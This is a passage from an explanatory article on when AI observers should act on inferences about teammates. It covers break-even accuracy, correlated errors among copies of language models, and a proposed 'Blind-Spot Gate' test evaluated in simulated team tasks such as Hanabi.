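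All four guarantees concern completing the task, so an observer that injures someone before finishing still satisfies the first three. Albrecht and colleagues leave the more general problem of maximising rewards to later work.

### Break-even accuracy

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, include the cost of mistakes. They give doing nothing a value of 0 and acting on a correct inference a value of 1. If a share a of the inferences are correct, and acting on a wrong one has value L, the average benefit of acting is

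B = a + (1 − a)L

This is positive when a(1 − L) > −L. If L is negative, acting therefore pays only when

a > −L / (1 − L)

The accuracy has to be above 2/3 if L = −2 and above 4/5 if L = −4. If acting on a wrong inference is no worse than doing nothing, any accuracy above zero is enough.

Suppose Rob infers which box Alice is walking to and clears a path for her. His inferences are right 75% of the time, and a right one saves her a minute. If a wrong one delays her by two minutes, clearing a path saves her 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 minutes on average. If it delays her by four minutes, she loses 0.25 minutes on average, and Rob should leave the boxes alone. Rob's model is the same in both cases, so whether it is good enough to act on depends on how much his mistakes delay her.

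The break-even point depends on how well the team does without help. In one of Beaumaster and Schrater's simulations, workers find reasonable jobs for themselves, and a bad assignment disrupts that. When the workers instead stayed idle until they were assigned a job, the break-even point disappeared, because a wrong assignment no longer interrupted useful work.

A high accuracy can also be lower than a simple rule would achieve. Players of the negotiation game Diplomacy judged correctly whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time, but trusting every message would have been right 94.9% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that acting on these suspicions is worthwhile only if believing a lie does more than six times as much harm as making a false accusation.

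### Accuracy about minds and accuracy about actions

In these experiments, a is accuracy about hidden facts, such as a worker's preferences or the way a player interprets hints, rather than accuracy in predicting actions. Suppose Alice walks down a corridor that leads to both boxes. A model with the wrong goal can predict all her steps in the corridor, so it is 100% accurate about her actions and 0% accurate about her goal. Rob needs to put the accuracy about her actions in the formula if he only has to keep out of her way, but the accuracy about her goal if he is going ahead to clear a space around her box.

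A high average can also hide errors in the inferences that matter. In the calendar task, Yin and colleagues found that when news of a change reached only some people, an observer who assumed everyone knew everyone's actual schedule would get 98.5% of the calendar entries right but every outdated belief wrong. A helpful colleague would want to correct those outdated beliefs.

The formula also assumes that the machine acts on its inferences. In *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves when asked, but it earned 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, about as bad as choosing at random. Playing the best reply to its predictions would have reduced that gap to 0.05 points per round.

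Llama 2 is obsolete, but some recent small models have a similar problem. When Yin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the correct beliefs of everyone in the house, it completed 30 of 40 household tasks instead of 22. Qwen3.5-9B completed one instead of two, so more accurate inferences would not have helped it. In 35 of the 40 tasks, it never assigned anybody a job.

### When errors coincide

A team usually depends on several inferences at once. Suppose two robots each infer which exit Alice will use to escape a burning building, and each is right 80% of the time. If each robot brings a mask to the exit it inferred, she goes without one only when both are wrong. If they must carry her out together on a stretcher, they fail when either is wrong.

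| | Mask: fails if both are wrong | Stretcher: fails if either is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |
| Fully shared errors | 20% | 20% |

If the robots are always wrong at the same time, the second mask adds no protection. The same overlap helps with the stretcher task, because the two errors spoil one attempt instead of two. In general, if both robots are wrong on the same attempt with probability m, the mask task fails with probability m and the stretcher task fails with probability 0.4 − m.

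Beaumaster and Schrater say that damage "compounds" when an error does more harm if there is already another one, as in the first task, and "overlaps" when it does less, as in the second. They prove that if errors tend to coincide, a threshold calculated for independent errors is too lenient when damage compounds and too strict when it overlaps.

### Why accuracy alone cannot settle it

In the mask example, two teams with the same accuracy can require opposite decisions. Suppose acting is worth 1 unless both robots are wrong, when it is worth −9. If both are wrong with probability m, the average benefit is 1 − 10m. With independent errors, m is 0.04 and the benefit is 0.6. With fully shared errors, m is 0.2 and the benefit is −1. Both teams have an accuracy of 80%, so a rule based only on accuracy will give the same decision for both and be wrong about one of them.

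Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version. Let m(S) be the probability that every inference in a set S is wrong. Let β(S) be the effect of those errors occurring together, beyond the effects of the smaller groups of errors within S. The average benefit is then

B = Σ β(S) × m(S)

The sum includes the empty set, for which m is 1 and β is the value of acting when every inference is right. The theorem assumes that acting helps if every inference is right and hurts if every inference is wrong. Then, even if a decision rule accounts for the damage done by every combination of errors, accuracies are enough for it to decide correctly about every possible model only if β is zero for every set of two or more inferences. That is, each error must do the same damage whatever other errors there are. If errors interact only in pairs, the rule also needs the frequency of each pair, and so on for larger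 sets.

For two inferences, the proof goes like this:

1. Start with independent errors. Take a small probability η from "only the first is wrong" and another η from "only the second is wrong". Add η to "both are wrong" and η to "neither is wrong". Each inference is still wrong exactly as often as before, but m has risen by η.
2. If the two errors interact, this changes the benefit. There is therefore a best and a worst pattern of errors for any given accuracy, with different benefits.
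3. When accuracy is close to zero, even the best pattern hurts. When it is close to one, even the worst pattern helps. Both benefits change continuously in between.
4. As accuracy rises, the best pattern therefore starts to help before the worst one does. At some accuracy between those points, one pattern helps and the other hurts.

The theorem doesn't give the width of this range, and accuracy can still be useful. In the mask example, m can't be larger than either robot's error rate, so acting helps at any accuracy above 90%, regardless of how often the errors coincide. If the errors are independent, 68% is enough. A 90% threshold is therefore safe but rules out many useful teams.

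### Thresholds in three simulated teams

Beaumaster and Schrater tested this in three tasks. In task assignment, a coordinator gives jobs to 12 workers, each following one of ten hidden rules. In foraging, a coordinator groups six foragers without knowing how strong each one is, and a group must be strong enough to collect food. The third task is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Here, some players take a colour hint to mean "play this card" and others take it to mean "keep it", so each of the four players has to infer which convention each of the other three uses.

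The researchers first gave the teams inferences with a known rate of independent errors and varied the cost of a mistake.

| Task | Cost of a mistake, from low to high | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | From a wasted round to losing a worker for several rounds | 66% to 78% |
| Foraging | From no penalty for a failed attempt to a penalty of 1 | 32% to 64% |
| Hanabi | From five lives per game to one | 62% to 85% |

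Some errors never cause the heavily penalized kind of failure. If the coordinator confuses two rules that lead a worker to the same type of job, the break-even accuracy is 26% no matter how large the penalty is. If it underestimates a forager, it only sends too many helpers.

In Hanabi with five lives, acting on beliefs about teammates does better than ignoring the conventions only if those beliefs are more than 62% accurate, assuming that players' errors are independent. If every player has the same belief about a given teammate, and so makes the same mistakes, the beliefs must be more than 73% accurate. At 70% accuracy, players with independent errors achieve 26% of the gain available from perfect information, while players with shared errors do worse than if they had ignored the conventions.

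The next experiments used inferences from real learned models. In task assignment, seven classifiers identified workers' rules with 42% to 53% accuracy, below every threshold in the table for that task. But acting on their answers was better than doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors led to the wrong type of job. In Hanabi, a Bayesian model inferred the conventions publicly, so all the players shared its mistakes. Two versions of this model were accurate enough to be approved but did worse than a team with no inferences.

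### Three copies of one language model

Adding more observers might guard against one observer's mistakes. To test this, Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games and infer each player's convention. They gave three players separate answers from the same model and counted how often all three were wrong about the fourth. The next table covers only players who had received a hint, because there was no evidence about the others.

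| Team of three | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent | Worth how many independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Mix of four Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column gives the n for which (error rate of one observer)ⁿ equals the rate at which all three are wrong. From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error rate of one observer falls by about two thirds, but the joint error rate falls by less than half. Three copies of Opus 5.5 are equivalent to little more than one independent observer.

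When GPT-5.4-mini gave a wrong answer about a player who had received a hint, three further answers were all wrong too in 41% of cases. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. The better model made fewer chance errors, which another attempt might correct, and a larger share of its errors recurred every time. Much of the overlap in errors arose because some players were hard for every model to read. With extra reasoning at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much per answer but was no more accurate about these players.

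Other studies have found the same pattern outside games. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Counting the models or companies in a system may therefore overstate its diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

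People also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Beaumaster and Schrater found that, among the most accurate tenth of forecasters in a large tournament, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. The rate would have been 0.15% if their errors had been independent.

It is less clear how much mixing different language models helps. In Hanabi, the members of the mixed Claude team were all wrong at the same time less often than three copies of Opus 5.5, even though they were less accurate on average. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which covers rough estimates of unknown quantities, found no mixed team significantly better than the best team of identical models. Teams of 30 typically reduced error by only 1% to 2% compared with a single model. The difference may come from how the teams used their answers. Averaging can't remove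 an error that all the members share, whereas in a task like Hanabi, one player who reads a teammate correctly may be enough to save a card.

### The Blind-Spot Gate

Beaumaster and Schrater propose replacing the accuracy threshold with a test called the Blind-Spot Gate, which estimates the benefit of acting in a particular team and task:

B̂ = b₀ + Σ qᵤcᵤ + Σ mᵤᵥIᵤᵥ

1. Simulate the team with every inference right. This gives b₀.
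2. Simulate the same games again with one inference made wrong on purpose. The change in the result is cᵤ, the effect of error u on its own.
3. Do the same with pairs of wrong inferences. Iᵤᵥ is the effect of the pair beyond the effects of the two separate errors.
4. From the model's recorded answers, measure how often it makes each error (qᵤ) and each pair of errors together (mᵤᵥ).
5. Act only if B̂ is positive.

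For the two robots with masks, b₀ is 1, a single error has no effect, and the two errors together have an effect of −10, so the formula again gives 1 − 10m.

The researchers compared this rule with others on 57 combinations of language-model team and task setting. They made each decision on a random half of the games, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. They counted an approval as harmful if the benefit in the half used for scoring was significantly below zero.

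| Rule | Harmful approvals per repetition | Repetitions with at least one | Average benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 3.2 | 20 of 20 | 0.056 |
| Costs of single errors only | 8.6 | 20 of 20 | 0.085 |
| Adding pairs, but assuming independent errors | 1.5 | 13 of 20 | 0.023 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.021 |
| Trying the model out and measuring the result | 0.3 | 4 of 20 | 0.008 |

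Taking into account how much harm each error does on its own led to worse decisions than using accuracy, because most of the damage in Hanabi comes from errors that occur together. The gate is also cautious, turning down about nine useful combinations per repetition. A direct trial lost the least benefit overall, but it requires letting the team act on inferences that may be harmful. In Hanabi, the gate did better than a trial with records of 20 games or fewer, and a trial did better with 80 or more.

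The gate also worked on models that the researchers had not used to develop it. It approved most of the classifiers that the accuracy threshold rejected. On the Bayesian model for Hanabi, the gate made a harmful approval in 1 of 20 repetitions, while the accuracy threshold did so in 17.

The gate ignores interactions among three or more errors, so the researchers advise against relying on it when a model makes more than about four interacting errors per game. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about eight in task assignment. The gate rejected the model, even though acting on its answers helped when mistakes did little harm.

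A bigger obstacle is the need for a simulator that lets somebody insert a chosen false belief and then shows how the team would respond. This is easy if the teammates are programs. If Alice is a person, the simulator needs a model of how she reacts when Rob clears the wrong path, and that model could have the same faults as the one being tested. Measuring the error rates also requires knowing what she really wanted. Labels like those players gave in the box-carrying task could provide this, but they may be wrong too.

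Beaumaster and Schrater registered many of their predictions before running the tests, and some of those predictions failed. They correctly predicted that judging models by accuracy would mean rejecting useful models in task assignment and approving harmful ones in Hanabi. Two of the failed predictions were that the gate would make no harmful approvals on the Bayesian model and that adding interactions among three errors would improve the gate's estimates. These two failures concern how well the gate performs, not the general argument about costs and shared errors.

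An observer can act on some of its inferences and not others. In 30 further Hanabi settings, players acted on the Bayesian model's inferences only for teammates it had some evidence about, and gave other teammates hints that were safe under either convention. In all 30 settings, this beat acting on every inference. After a single round of watching, it achieved at least 30% of the gain available from perfect information, while acting on every inference did worse than using none.
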